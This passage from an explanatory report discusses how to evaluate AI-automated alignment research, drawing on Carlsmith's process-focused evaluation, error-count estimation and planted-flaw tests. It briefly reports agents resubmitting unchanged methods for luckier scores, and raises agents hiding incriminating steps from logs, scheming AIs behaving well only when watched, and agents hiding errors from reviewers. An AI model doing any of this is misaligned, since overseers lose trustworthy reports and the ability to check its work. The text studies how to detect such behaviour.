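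Chen and colleagues caught some AI agents resubmitting unchanged methods to get a luckier score. People do something similar when they try many comparisons and report the best one. A partial remedy is to record every attempt and judge a result more strictly the more attempts it took, as statisticians do when they test many hypotheses.

### Judging the researcher as well as the research

A record of attempts is evidence about how a result came about, which the result alone can't provide. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check the equations or look into the professors who wrote it, and most people do some of both.

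Carlsmith points out that researchers rely on process more than they may realise when they judge each other's work. They usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research, rather than to flatter them or cheat. They may have no such assurance about an AI, so a review that is good enough for human work may not be good enough for AI work that looks identical.

As far as anyone knows, the researchers in the earlier cases were sincere and competent, and their results were still wrong. Sincere researchers don't sabotage their work, but they can still deceive themselves. Even if developers could be sure that an AI researcher had good intentions, they could expect those intentions to prevent errors only as well as they did in human research.

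Details of how the research was done are more useful than the researchers' motives. Readers would have been more cautious from the start if they had known which data the histogram in the contrast-consistent search paper showed, or how the team that tested autoencoder probes had first picked its winners. An agent can leave a log of every failed attempt, which no human researcher provides. Chen and colleagues searched such logs and caught cheating. In this respect agents may be easier to check than people, as long as they don't learn to keep incriminating steps out of the log.

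For AI, Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question about generalisation. People can check an AI's work in some areas, and they need to know whether it works equally well in areas they can't check. To find out, they can run experiments on its behaviour or look inside it. Looking inside it means using methods discussed in this report, including probes that were supposed to reveal what a model believes. If those methods can mislead people, they are a weak basis for trusting an AI that people will then use to improve those same methods. Carlsmith thinks experiments on behaviour could be very powerful even without much insight into the network, provided researchers can rule out scheming, since a scheming AI could behave well only while they are watching.

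Carlsmith also expects some alignment research to be much easier to judge than the rest. People have a good record in fields such as physics and biology, where they can settle disputes with experiments or formal proofs. He thinks much alignment research, including interpretability, is of this kind. People have a weaker record in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, because they can only think and argue about the answers. Some alignment work resembles these fields, such as deciding which dangers to expect or how to combine evidence into an argument that a system is safe. He hopes AI can automate the experimental work first, and that the many resulting experiments will improve the methods for judging everything else.

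The corrections fit Carlsmith's account, since each relied on an experiment or, for contrast-consistent search, on both an experiment and a proof. The selection of cases guaranteed this fit, because a method qualified only if someone had published a test of its central claim. The record therefore provides no evidence about the research that Carlsmith worries about most.

Bowkis and colleagues would add that even experimental work contains many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a result. The interpretability cases support both sides. As Bowkis and colleagues would expect, the experiments were easy to check but their interpretation wasn't. However, the wrong interpretations made predictions that somebody could eventually test. It remains in dispute whether such tests would come soon enough. Corrections by outside groups often took around eight months, and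 a developer could deploy a new agent and set it to work on its successor in less time.

### Why the record gives no miss rate

Every known error is one that somebody caught, so counting known errors doesn't give the *miss rate*, which is the share of all errors that nobody caught. If people have caught eight errors and missed two, the miss rate is 20%. If they have caught eight and missed 72, it is 90%. The published record would look the same in both cases, because an error that nobody has caught looks like a sound result.

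Researchers could estimate how many errors remain undiscovered in a set of papers with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams search the same papers separately. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the errors the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of all the errors, for a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is too low if the errors one team misses are also hard for the other to find, which is likely for people with similar training and even more likely for two copies of the same model. Two teams working in very different ways would give a better estimate.

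### Testing safety researchers on faulty work

The other solution is to plant the errors, so that the total is known from the start. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a post that summarises a longer paper, describes a proposal to test whether AI safety researchers notice flaws. They would be given faulty research outputs, or a faulty model, without being told about the flaws. If they miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find complex ones, even when the AI isn't scheming.

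The author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, for reasons the post doesn't give, but that a similar approach might. The author is no longer seriously working on it and suggests that others could skip the experiment, assume that people are bad at finding such flaws, and start on remedies. The closest existing study is the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, which tested several teams' methods for examining a model more than their ability to judge research.

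A test of whether researchers can find planted flaws would probably face several obstacles. Researchers who know they are being tested will look harder than usual, and hiding the test means deceiving people whose cooperation the field needs. The pool of experts is small, and many of them would recognise a flaw taken from the literature. Missing simple flaws would be alarming, but finding them would be weak evidence that researchers could catch flaws that training had selected because people overlook them.

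Bowkis and colleagues propose several studies that avoid some of these problems. In one, non-experts judge tasks that experts can mark reliably, so that researchers can measure how much a given kind of review helps. In another, agents work on research problems that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so the organisers know the answers but the agents don't. In a third, which comes closest to the blind test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of AI. Because the agent would be trying to get the errors past reviewers, they should be harder to find than errors a person plants by hand.
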